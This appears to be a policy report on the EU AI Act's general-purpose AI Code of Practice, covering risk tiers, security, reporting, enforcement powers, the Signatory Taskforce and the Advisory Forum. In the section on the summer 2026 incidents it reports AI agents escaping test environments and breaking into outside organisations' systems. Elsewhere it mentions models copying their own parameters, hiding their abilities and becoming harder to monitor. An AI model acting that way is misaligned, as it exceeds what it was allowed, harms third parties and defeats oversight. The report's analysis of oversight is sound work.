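| 1 | Explain known flaws and write simple attack programs | Refusal training |
| 2 | Break into a realistic simulated company network without human help | Refusal training, monitoring, and access to sensitive functions for vetted users only |
| 3 | Repeatedly find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended infrastructure | No release |

If the tests place the model in tier 2, Tarnbeck has to show that the risk remaining with safeguards in place is acceptable. It must include a safety margin in case testers missed something, better tools make the model more capable, or users get around the safeguards.

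The Code does not specify where tier 2 begins, how large the margin should be or how much risk is too much. A competitor could set its tier 2 higher, classify an identical model as tier 1 and release it with refusal training alone. Both companies could have followed the procedure, though the AI Office might reject the competitor's reasons. Tarnbeck could also redraw its tiers when a model got too close to the top, but it would have to record and explain the change.

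Letting companies set the tiers is defensible because there is no agreed way to measure danger, and a limit written into the Code in 2025 might have been useless by 2027. But companies have a conflict of interest, since they lose money if their models exceed the limits they set. Requiring them to justify those limits to a regulator reduces the conflict only as far as the regulator can judge the justification.

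If Tarnbeck concludes that the risk is unacceptable, it must take measures to make the risk acceptable before it proceeds. These can include restricting the model, withholding it or, after release, withdrawing it. Tarnbeck must then add protections and repeat the whole assessment. The rule also covers further development and use inside the company, so it applies even if Tarnbeck decides not to sell the model.

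### Protecting the model and its users

Tarnbeck largely chooses its own safeguards. The Code gives examples, such as filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask, and opening access in stages, but requires none of them. Whatever Tarnbeck chooses has to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it, so a filter that fails as soon as a user rephrases a request would fall short.

The Code is more prescriptive about security against theft, since someone who steals the model's parameters can remove its safeguards. Tarnbeck has to define which attackers it will defend against. At a minimum, the Code requires it to plan for insiders and for a group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The Code counts AI models as insiders, so Tarnbeck must also guard against its own model copying its parameters to another computer. Hackers working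 for a foreign government would come under "other expected threat actors", and Tarnbeck decides whether to expect them.

An appendix lists concrete measures. Tarnbeck should keep a register of every device that stores the parameters, encrypt the parameters, run background checks on staff who could access them, and confine models to isolated computing environments. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. None of this applies to a model if anyone can already download the parameters of a more capable one, because stealing the weaker model would give an attacker little.

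### Reporting to the AI Office

In its Model Report, Tarnbeck has to explain why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The report must include all the relevant test results, at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports by outside evaluators. It must also describe the principles the model should follow, provide the model's standing instructions (the system prompt), and outline how Tarnbeck intends to develop the model over the next six months.

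The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. But it may not receive the report until the day of release, or three weeks later if Tarnbeck qualifies for the delay. The chapter doesn't require Tarnbeck to wait for a reply. If the Office finds the reasoning poor, it can use the Act's enforcement powers, but customers may already be using the model by then.

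Release also determines when the Model Report is due. If Tarnbeck used the model only inside the company, it would still have to assess the risk, but the chapter would set no date for the report. That is a weakness in the chapter, because a model like this one could cause damage before anyone outside the company had access to it.

After release, Tarnbeck must update the report if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. If it wants to give the model new tools that materially change what the model can do, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before customers get the tools.

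### Responsibility, incidents and records

The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles, and Tarnbeck is presumed to comply if it fills them as the Code prescribes. A board committee oversees the work, while the executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks they create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not also run research or products. An internal auditor or someone similar reports to the board on whether the system for managing risk works. Tarnbeck may organise itself differently, but then it is no longer presumed to comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these rules in more detail.

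Tarnbeck must report the November break-in, a serious cybersecurity breach, within five days of learning that its model was involved. It would have two days if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what Tarnbeck is doing about it. An analysis of the root cause, including the prompts the criminals used and the safeguards that failed, can follow. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

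Tarnbeck must keep its incident records for at least five years and its documentation of the model for at least ten years after release. It has to publish summaries of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information from them.

### What an outsider could check

Many of these duties have a part that someone outside the company could verify and a part that rests on the company's judgement.

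| Subject | Checkable | A matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | It contains every required item, and the AI Office received it on time | Whether it is state of the art |
| Risk identification | It covers the four mandatory risks | Which other risks are systemic, and which scenarios matter |
| Testing | Outsiders took part, or the company gave a permitted reason why not | Whether the tests drew out the model's full abilities |
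| Acceptance of risk | The tiers are measurable, and at least one is out of reach | Where the tiers begin, the safety margin, and what is acceptable |
| Security | The listed measures are in place | Whether substitutes are as good, and which further attackers to expect |
| Responsibility | Named people fill the four roles | Whether they have enough resources and a healthy attitude to risk |
| Incidents | The reports arrived on time and are complete | Whether the model contributed to the harm |
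| Publication | A summary is online | Whether publication was necessary in the first place |

Among outsiders, only the AI Office could check most of the items in the middle column, because it receives the full documents and can request more. Journalists and researchers can check only a few things themselves, such as the criteria for giving evaluators access after release and the procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which Tarnbeck has to publish.

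The checkable provisions mostly concern procedure. Checking them can show that Tarnbeck tested its model and wrote down its reasons, but a company could pass every check and still release something dangerous. The written reasons are still useful. If Tarnbeck states that its case depends on users being unable to bypass its filters, and a researcher then bypasses them, the company has to revisit its decision. Its forecast of when it will reach tier 3 can also be checked against what happens.

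Comparing companies is harder. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, examines biological risk, one of the mandatory risks, and finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and report it. Their methods, baselines and formats differ, so even a regulator with all the reports has trouble ranking the models. The paper also finds that evaluations cover special programmes for trusted users less consistently. Tarnbeck's plan to give vetted users more access would raise the same problem for cyberattacks.

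### How the state of the art raises the standard

Many of the duties that rest on judgement refer to the "state of the art". Tarnbeck's framework, tests, risk modelling and estimates of harm must all meet that standard. The glossary reproduced by the Future of Life Institute defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at a given time. The word "appropriate", which occurs throughout the chapter, will also often mean at least the state of the art. A signatory can use a less advanced method only if that method conclusively rules out the risk.

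These definitions let the standard rise without anyone amending the Code. Suppose that in January 2028 a university publishes a much better way to measure a model's hacking ability, and only a few laboratories use it at first. A material improvement in test methods is one of the listed grounds for updating a Model Report, so if the new method casts serious doubt on Tarnbeck's earlier results, the company has to assess its model again. By the time most of its competitors have adopted the method, researchers may have developed a better one, but the method will also be best practice, and Tarnbeck would struggle to justify anything weaker.

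No person or body has the job of declaring what the state of the art is. Tarnbeck decides first, and must record why it relied on a particular method in case the AI Office asks. The Office can disagree, and signatories must read the chapter in line with the Office's guidance on the Act. They may also be able to rely on international standards that cover the same topics. A dispute could reach the EU's Court of Justice, probably years after the release.

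Companies have a great deal of influence over what counts as best practice and the state of the art. Best practice is by definition what providers accept, so the standard could fall if they all dropped an expensive test. The state of the art is harder for them to control because it includes research by outsiders, but much of the relevant work happens inside the companies, and nobody can hold a provider to a method that a competitor keeps secret. A company that publishes a better method may also create more work for itself and other providers. The Code tries to offset this by encouraging signatories to share methods and by recognising more efficient ways of reaching the same level of safety.

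The AI Office could correct for much of this if it followed the research closely, but the chairs doubted that it could do so. They wrote in their statement that its staff were excellent but too few and always facing urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of studying developments at the forefront of AI. They proposed a special unit for this, and 100 people for the AI safety unit alone. Without that expertise, the rule could favour whichever company explains its methods most persuasively.

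### The inquiry into energy data

The Code may require less than the Act in at least one place. An annex to the Act requires providers to document a model's "known or estimated" energy consumption, as the Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* explains. The Code's transparency chapter, however, contains an exemption for missing energy data. The MEP Sergey Lagodinsky, who complained to the European Ombudswoman about the exemption, argued that it makes the documentation duty unenforceable, Bertuzzi reported.

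His reading of the law is persuasive. The word "estimated" suggests that legislators wanted an approximation when exact figures were unavailable. A voluntary code cannot cancel a legal duty, so a signatory that used the exemption might follow the Code and still break the Act. But the Commission had already accepted the Code as adequate, which would make it awkward to punish a company for relying on it.

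Lagodinsky had first asked the Commission to bring the Code into line with the Act. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. If that is right, the Commission would have to tolerate a flaw in any one provision, whether or not it concerns energy data, or reject the entire Code, which it is unlikely to do over a single line in a form.

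When the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened her inquiry, she asked the Commission to explain both this position and the exemption. She also asked how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity across the EU, as Lagodinsky had suggested. The 2026 amendments made that question moot by removing the Commission's power to do so.

Anjinho closed the inquiry in October 2026. The outcome, published on 8 October in the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), was encouragement that does not bind the Commission or by itself change the Code. The Commission has meanwhile ordered a study on how to measure the energy that AI uses in training and operation. The study is due to feed into a measurement framework for the Act and possibly an energy label. A common method would make it harder for providers to say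 that they cannot produce an estimate.

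## Signing, interpreting and enforcing the EU code

Signing the Code gives a company an easier way to show that it complies with the AI Act, but adds no new legal duties. Articles 53 and 55 of the Act bind the providers they cover whether or not they sign, and the Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not for breaking the Code. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code, which makes supervision more predictable and cuts paperwork. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take account of commitments under a code when it sets a fine, so signing could lower the amount.

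These benefits depend on following the Code. A company that signs and then ignores it is arguably worse off than one that never signed, because it has told its regulator in writing what it would do.

A senior executive can sign the code for a company at any time, and the company can withdraw at any time. The European Commission says the AI Office will invite signatories to sign any revised version, so a revision does not bind them automatically. This reduces the speed advantage that codes are supposed to have over statutes. The AI Office can update the text fairly quickly, but signatories would have to sign a stricter version and could refuse.

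The AI Office was also lenient at first, accepting that some measures, such as the security requirements, would take time to implement. It said it would treat signatories that had not finished as acting in good faith.

A signature has legal value only because the Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate, meaning that it covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission published its opinion on 1 August 2025, three weeks after the Code came out and one day before the duties took effect. The finding applies to the Code's text, not to any company's conduct. It was never much in doubt, because the Commission was judging the result of a process that its own AI Office had organised, and on 17 July the Office had already invited companies to sign.

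### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters of the code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral AI. The other 14 are Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Almawave, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, had signed only the safety and security chapter. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on EU digital rules, had counted 29 signatories in February. Some companies may have withdrawn since then, or the newsletter may have counted differently.

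The list includes most of the leading Western developers but not Meta. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are missing too.

Meta confirmed in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that go far beyond the Act. The complaint about going beyond the Act has some basis in the case of external evaluation, but the one about legal uncertainty is harder to follow. A company that does not sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough, without an agreed text to point to, and that seems less certain than signing.

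xAI said that it supported AI safety but that the rest of the Act and the Code was "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright part an overreach. It therefore accepted the chapter with ten commitments and rejected the two chapters with one commitment each. The Commission allows this, but xAI loses the benefit of the Code for the subjects it left out and must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

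A company can sign the code without approving of it. When Google announced that it would sign, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote that the Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI".

### Complying without a signature

A provider that does not sign must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those the Code prescribes. Suppose a provider uses only its own staff to test its model's hacking ability. Its gap analysis would note that the Code calls for independent evaluators, and the provider would then argue that its internal team gives the same assurance, perhaps because the team reports to the board and publishes its methods.

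The Code is therefore the benchmark even for companies that reject it. They can depart from any measure, but they have to explain why to an office that helped produce the Code.

The Commission also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information and model access throughout a model's life. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) argued that the AI Office could attract more signatures by making this difference in treatment visible, with Meta as the obvious case. So far the difference is hard to see from outside, and the first companies reported to be facing formal investigation, OpenAI and Anthropic, have both signed the whole Code.

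### The Signatory Taskforce

The Code relies so much on words like "appropriate" that after companies sign it, they and the AI Office still have to settle much of its meaning. They do some of this in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and only signatories can join. Membership is optional, but most signatories have joined, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the members.

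Taskforce members exchange views on how to apply the commitments and discuss new research and technology. They may comment on guidance that the AI Office is preparing, though the Office must still hold its usual public consultations. The Taskforce can collect views from outsiders. It must meet at least once a year, and either the Office or the members can ask for more meetings. The Office publishes the rules of procedure, a list of members and a short summary of each meeting, leaving out commercially confidential matters.

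The Taskforce first met on 30 January 2026 to start work on guidance, technical developments and research. It met again on 13 March, 27 March and 17 July. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* summarises the July meeting, which best shows how broad these discussions can be.

One subject was what companies should learn from how customers use a model after release. The AI Office explained that this data can complement pre-release tests and help a provider assess systemic risk. Three months later, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen listed monitoring how models are used among the subjects of the Office's formal requests for information. Companies that attended in July therefore had an early indication of the regulator's interest in the subject.

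Another was "marginal-risk" clauses, which some developers include in their safety frameworks. These clauses let a company go ahead with a more capable model than its own limits would otherwise allow if a competitor has released something potentially unsafe. The reasoning is that the public gains little from one company's restraint when the danger already exists. But every company can use a competitor's release to justify its own, and the limits then fall to the level of the least careful developer. The AI Office told members that they should use these clauses only with appropriate safeguards and in exceptional circumstances, which leaves open what counts as exceptional.

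The meeting also covered a copyright measure. Signatories must let rightsholders find out which web crawlers (programs that copy pages for training) they use and how those crawlers treat robots.txt, the file where a website states what crawlers may copy. The AI Office reminded members that they must also disclose any other methods they use to detect opt-outs, and make this information public.

### A room without civil society

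Civil society organisations, authors, academics and the companies that build products on the models have no seat on the Taskforce. They could read and comment on each published draft of the code, but they now see the outcome of the Taskforce's work in summaries that may be a few paragraphs long.

Werner notes that the Taskforce resembles the permanent task force for the EU's code on disinformation. The disinformation task force is more open, because fact-checkers and campaign groups can sign that code and sit on its task force alongside the platforms. The AI Office copied the rule that signatories are members, but only model providers can sign the AI code, so the Taskforce consists of companies and their regulator.

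There are decent reasons to keep Taskforce meetings closed to outsiders. An engineer is more likely to admit that a safeguard keeps failing if no campaigner or journalist is listening, and the AI Office needs to hear such admissions early. Discussing in a large meeting how to get around a filter could help attackers. Also, only the members have to carry out the commitments. They cannot amend the Code in the Taskforce, and any formal guidance still has to go through public consultation.

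Confidentiality between competitors is a weaker argument for excluding consumer groups, because the competitors all attend the same meetings. A company that wants to keep a trade secret from Google would not reveal it in front of Google, whether or not a consumer group was present.

Public consultation is also a limited safeguard because it applies only to formal guidance. An understanding between the AI Office and the main developers can shape practice without becoming guidance. Under the Code, best practice is what providers accept as best, and they learn what other providers accept through the Taskforce. If most of them leave a meeting believing that a modest measure will satisfy the Office, they may act on that belief for the next year.

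Closed sessions make sense for security weaknesses and incidents. They are much harder to justify for marginal-risk clauses, which concern how much danger the public should accept because of competition between companies. That question can be discussed without revealing trade secrets. The AI Office could publish its position on such points with reasons, or admit a few outside members to some sessions, without losing the frank exchanges it wants.

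### The report on Commitment 8

The Commission has handled one part of the safety chapter more publicly. On 28 October 2026 it published a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, the allocation of the four roles, because that measure most needed clarification. It deals more briefly with a healthy attitude to risk and with the resources people in those roles need, which include staff, money, computing power and access to information.

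The report follows the method of a legal commentary. As the European Commission describes it, the analysis starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding text and related law, and finally the purpose of the rule. It also applies the general EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, the latter meaning that a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect. The report then compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into priorities for companies, with a detailed checklist for the four roles.

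A report like this has no legal force, but a company that departs from its supervisor's published checklist will want a good explanation. The report's reasoning is also public, so a law professor or a trade union can find a mistake and object.

This work is slow, though. The report came out more than fifteen months after the Code and covers one of its ten commitments. Company structure is also among the easier subjects, since other industries have long experience with risk committees and internal auditors. That experience is much less help in deciding how large a safety margin should be for a model that can hack.

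### What the Commission can do since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office spent the first year supporting companies, receiving information and holding technical discussions about compliance.

The limits of voluntary cooperation became visible with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model of its own while the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic also declined a meeting with MEPs and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, apparently because the invitation came at short notice. Anthropic did voluntarily offer ENISA access to the model. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen pointed out at the time that cooperation would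 become mandatory in August.

The new powers escalate, as Christoph sets out:

| Article | What the Commission can do | When it can do so |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | When it needs them to check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, with access that may extend to source code | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
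| 93 | Require a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk |
| 101 | Fine the company | When a breach is intentional or negligent |

The Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the company before it demands access or measures. If the company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. EU competition authorities settle many cases this way. Settling is quicker than litigation, but the public may never learn whether the company broke the law.

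The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The 3% ceiling is lower than those in the Digital Services Act (6%) and the EU's data protection regulation (4%).

The EU can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Article 101 applies the full 3% ceiling to model providers that refuse information or access. Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% or €7.5 million, but that figure matches Article 99, on fines for misleading national authorities.

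Procedural rules followed on 10 August. They cover how companies must give access to a model, how the Commission picks outside experts, and a company's rights to see the file and respond to preliminary findings when it faces a fine (the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

### The summer incidents

The first serious test came days before the enforcement powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

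Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by September 2026, when it published more detail in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with their tasks. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned and reckless, but found no attempt to conceal it.

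Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

### From questions to planned investigations

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information". In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler found them less simple than the heading suggests. The Office evidently expected companies to have already worked out whether their models carried systemic risk, written their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or complied some other way. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about Article 55. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he saw the process from their side. He describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

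The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said the requests had not gone to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. This may be why the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became public only in October. Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews article in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

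On 9 October, Virkkunen described the requests to the Scientific Panel, which held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents that day. The questions covered external evaluation, the monitoring of use, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Code has provisions on all three, so the Office appears to be basing its questions on it.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

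Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced an investigation.

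Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered other companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and *The Indian Express* in September. Neither company is mentioned in the reports about planned investigations. The Commission may know of relevant differences between the cases, but if it proceeds against only two companies, it will have to explain why.

### Does the Act cover testing before release?

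An exemption for research could block a formal case. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models from the Act before the models reach the market or enter service. Both incidents happened during testing, and the lawyers whose doubts Constantin reports think the Commission therefore has no power over them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also presents the cases as raising the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

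On a plain reading, the lawyers have a strong argument, but it depends on the model's status. The exemption ends once a model is on the market, so it would not protect further tests of a model that customers were already using. It is less clear whether the exemption covers tests of a new version. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run and including later development by the same provider, so an unreleased upgrade might count as part of a model already on the market. However, the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice.

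Article 2(8) contains an exception for testing "in real world conditions", but it does not fit well when an agent gets onto the internet because somebody misconfigured the test. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. The Commission could still argue that the exception applies because the hacked organisations were real.

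The Commission's best argument is probably in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development* as well as from its sale or use. The word would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. The companies' lawyers could answer that the duty begins only at release, when the provider must account for risks that arose earlier. Even this narrower reading might support a case. If a company released a model without having properly assessed the risk that it would escape during development, the breach would be the inadequate assessment, not the hack. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

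The victims' location also matters, because Article 55 concerns systemic risks at EU level. This would explain why the Commission keeps asking which organisations in the EU were affected.

The Code's safety chapter, which both OpenAI and Anthropic signed, covers development and use inside the company, and so goes further than the exemption would allow. But a voluntary code cannot extend a statute. If the exemption applies, the AI Office could conclude that the companies had failed to follow the Code and withdraw the benefits of signing, but it could not fine them for it.

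Legislators had a sensible reason for the exemption, since most research never leads to a product and supervising all of it would be wasteful. But the result would be odd for the most capable models. Testers deliberately switch off their safeguards and give them hacking tools, so an accident may be more dangerous during testing than after release. Other EU law, such as the rules against computer crime, would still apply, but the office with expertise in these models would have no role until the company decided to sell one.

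### Slow, short of staff and dependent on the companies

The charge that the AI Office is slow is only partly fair, because it is moving at about the same pace as the Commission did with the Digital Services Act. The office sent its first requests 22 days after it gained the power to do so. If it opens investigations in December or January, that will be four to five months after its powers began. Under the Digital Services Act, which the same Commission enforces, duties for large platforms applied from August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, that December.

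The comparison with the Digital Services Act suggests that enforcement could be slow. None of the early cases under that act led to a fine in the first year, as Christoph notes, and X received its first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025. At that speed, a decision on the 2026 incidents would arrive in late 2028, when the models involved will be long obsolete, though binding commitments could come sooner.

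The shortage of staff is better documented. The unit that holds the new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety. The Office is recruiting 38 more people to monitor AI companies, Fortune (2026) reported. If all 38 are added to the existing staff, the total will be between 74 and 78. The advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph adds that the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act was larger and had years of competition cases to draw on, and that few outside evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models. The 2026 amendments also gave the Office more to supervise, including many AI systems whose provider also built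 the underlying model.

In November, Pour Demain also helped organise an open letter to EU leaders, with The Future Society and the French group CeSIA. Two MEPs and several researchers joined them, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

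This last criticism seems the most serious. The Commission learned about the summer incidents because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them, and its main response so far has been to ask them for more information. The threat of a fine gives the companies a reason to answer truthfully only if the Office might notice a false or incomplete answer. Article 92 would let the Office test a model directly, but the spokesperson's December statement implies that it had not yet done so with either company.

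New reporting channels may help somewhat. Since August, employees of AI companies can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool, and businesses that build on a model can report its provider, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The general complaint tool is for AI systems under the Office's supervision, such as a chatbot whose provider also built the model. Rights groups do not seem to have their own channel for complaints about a model alone.

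The planned investigations rely on disclosure but could also discourage it. If companies that publish their accidents face years of proceedings while quieter competitors face none, other companies may disclose less. The Commission could reduce that risk by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a lower fine and by testing models from companies that have reported nothing.

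## Advisory forums, expert panels and consortia

In the Signatory Taskforce, the AI Office hears mainly from model providers. Regulators turn to three types of standing bodies for other views and technical help. A stakeholder forum brings together representatives of different interests, such as consumers, unions and small businesses. An expert panel consists of individuals who are chosen for their expertise and speak for themselves. In a consortium, organisations do technical work together, such as designing a test and running it on the same model.

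Advisory forums, expert panels and consortia suit different questions. A disability organisation on a forum can tell a regulator that a rule on recruitment software misses the harm its members suffer, which a computer scientist may not know. An expert panel can better judge whether a test would catch a model that hides its abilities. If no such test exists, a consortium might build one.

### The EU's Advisory Forum

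Article 67 of the AI Act created the Advisory Forum to advise the European Commission and the AI Board on applying the Act. The Commission expects members to attend plenary meetings, work in subgroups on particular themes, and provide opinions and recommendations at the request of the Board or the Commission. The forum's mandate covers the whole Act, so general-purpose models are only one of many subjects.

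According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the Commission must consult the Forum, among others, when it prepares a request for harmonised standards or drafts common specifications. Common specifications are technical rules the Commission can write itself if standards are missing or inadequate. The Forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report.

In choosing the 174 members, the Commission had to balance small and medium-sized companies against larger ones, and commercial interests against non-commercial ones. Members serve for two years and may serve a second term. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), its cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI hold permanent seats in addition to the 174 (FRA, 2026). The three standards organisations therefore help advise the Commission on requests that it will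 send to them. They know what their committees can deliver, but they also have an interest in what the Commission asks for.

Whether the membership is balanced depends on who counts as non-commercial. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), whose Karolina Iwanska sits on the Forum, found that 36 of the 174 members represent registered non-profits. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups focused on rights and the public interest. That figure is rough, and the true share of rights groups may be lower, because trade associations can also register as non-profits. But academics are also non-commercial, and ECNL's count probably excludes public universities. The Commission may well have met the legal requirement while leaving campaign groups outnumbered.

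### Nine months without a Forum

Applications closed in September 2025, but by April 2026 the Commission had not named the members. Thirty organisations and five individuals, several of them academics, then wrote to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office. The signatories included Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC, a public-service union federation and several disability groups.

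Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* criticises the AI Office for not properly answering repeated questions about the timetable. The signatories wrote that, without the Forum, many discussions took place mainly between the AI Office and the AI Board, and outsiders needed contacts and a presence in Brussels to contribute. Many of the groups also have uncertain funding and cannot easily reserve staff for a process with no set dates.

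The Forum first met on 19 June 2026, online. By then the AI Board had already held eight meetings, according to the European Commission. Much of the work on which the Forum might have advised was finished or well advanced:

| Date | Step taken before the Forum first met |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Commission published the Code and its guidelines on general-purpose models |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission found the Code adequate |
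| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI |
| 20 March 2026 | Drafters presented the second draft of a separate code, on AI-generated content, to the AI Board |
| First half of 2026 | The Commission worked on guidelines on prohibited uses and high-risk systems |

The Forum would have had no part in the Code even without the delay, because the Act's provisions on advisory bodies did not apply until 2 August 2025, after the Code was finished. Applications to join the Forum were still open on that date. The Commission could have set up a temporary group, but it already had about 1,000 participants in the drafting.

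The criticism applies more strongly to the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected in *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) that discussion of the package had been limited to "Reality Checks" with a small group drawn mostly from industry. The Forum first met less than six weeks before the amendments entered into force, too late for its advice to influence them.

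The Commission appointed the members on 1 June, about a month after the letter became public. The protest may have sped up the appointments. But the Commission announced the Scientific Panel on the same day and must have been working through the 700 applications for some time, so it might have appointed the members then anyway.

### The Forum starts work

At the second meeting, on 16 November, the members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs for two-year terms, neither of them from a large model developer. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, which had signed the protest letter, represents the non-commercial side. Catarina Santos Nunes, who represents the commercial side, is chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells predictive analytics software.

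The AI Act Advisory Forum was still deciding what to advise on at its second meeting, five months after its first. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the AI Office presented possible topics on which it wanted advice. Members split into groups to discuss the Forum's future work and either AI agents or AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends or partners.

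The co-chairs do have some access. Two days later, Lázaro Cabrera presented the Forum to the AI Board (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026). The Board's opinions carry legal weight with the Commission, so its members are a useful audience for someone from a rights group.

### The Scientific Panel

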